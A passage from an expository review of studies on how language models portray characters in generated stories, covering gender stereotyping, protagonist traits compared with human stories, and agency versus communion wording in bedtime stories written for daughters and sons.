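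It is unclear whether people did this less. Beguš compared word clouds of the crowdworkers' stories and judged the descriptions of male and female artificial humans interchangeable, apart from "beautiful" and "handsome". The clouds used different minimum frequencies for the two genders, and Beguš did not test the difference. Counting the same four attributes in the human stories would give a direct comparison.

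### Protagonists in human and newer model stories

*CASPER in the Machine* compares how models and people construct characters in general. Brei and colleagues collected 50 recent human stories in each of four genres and generated 4,400 stories with eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama, Phi-3 and Mistral. Llama 70B then judged each protagonist on eight pairs of opposites, including stylized (idealized or exaggerated) versus natural, changing versus static, and a resolved versus an open ending.

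Most protagonists in the models' stories had a resolved ending, while most in the human stories did not. Brei and colleagues conclude that models "play it safe". But the researchers had asked the models for "a complete short story", an instruction the Reddit writers did not get. A model that follows this instruction will resolve its story, so the difference may come from the prompt.

The models' protagonists were also more likely to change during the story, which is harder to attribute to the prompt. The results for stylization contradict each other. When compared by percentages, the models' characters were more stylized than people's, but when compared by majority labels, the typical character written by people was stylized and the typical model character was natural. This finding needs checking before anyone relies on it. The labels are also uncertain, because even expert annotators agreed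 only moderately on them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The study does not compare protagonists by gender or race, so it cannot show whether models stereotype some groups more than others, but it is more useful as evidence about plot and genre. The models' protagonists were rarely stylized in domestic stories and most often stylized in science fiction and fantasy. A model that put women in domestic stories and men in science fiction would therefore seem to portray women more naturally. Larger models did not produce noticeably different kinds of characters from smaller ones, so increasing model size alone is unlikely to solve this problem.

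### What model stories can show without a human baseline

Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) studied only model-written stories in *Once Upon a Bias*. They asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, changing only the storyteller, the family's country of origin and whether the child was a daughter or a son. They counted words from psychological dictionaries in about 63,000 stories, including agency words, which concern acting and achieving, and communion words, which concern warmth and relationships.

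| Words | Per 1,000 words, for daughters | Per 1,000 words, for sons | Adjusted change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| High assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| High sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |

The prompts were otherwise identical, so the child's gender must have caused these differences. When Muthukumarana and colleagues pooled the models, the differences had the same direction for all 12 storytellers and all 35 countries. Overall, the ratio of agency to communion words was 16 percent higher in stories for sons. The difference was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 49 percent. These findings don't require a human baseline, and neither does the argument that a model should not offer children different stories based on their gender.

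It is less clear what changed in the stories. The prompt gives the listener's gender, not the hero's, and the counts include words about every character. If the models wrote about girls for daughters and boys for sons, the difference would reflect the choice of hero as well as the plot and descriptions. Three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories. Their ratings of communion correlated well with the word counts (0.67), but their ratings of agency correlated only weakly (0.25, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The extra agency words may therefore not make the stories seem more active to a reader.

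Muthukumarana and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show amplification relative to human stories. Researchers could test for it by randomly assigning people to write for a daughter or a son from the same template. In the models' stories, the ratio of agency to communion words was 16 percent higher for sons. The models would be narrowing the human gap if the ratio in people's stories were 30 percent higher for sons, and exaggerating it if the ratio were only 5 percent higher.
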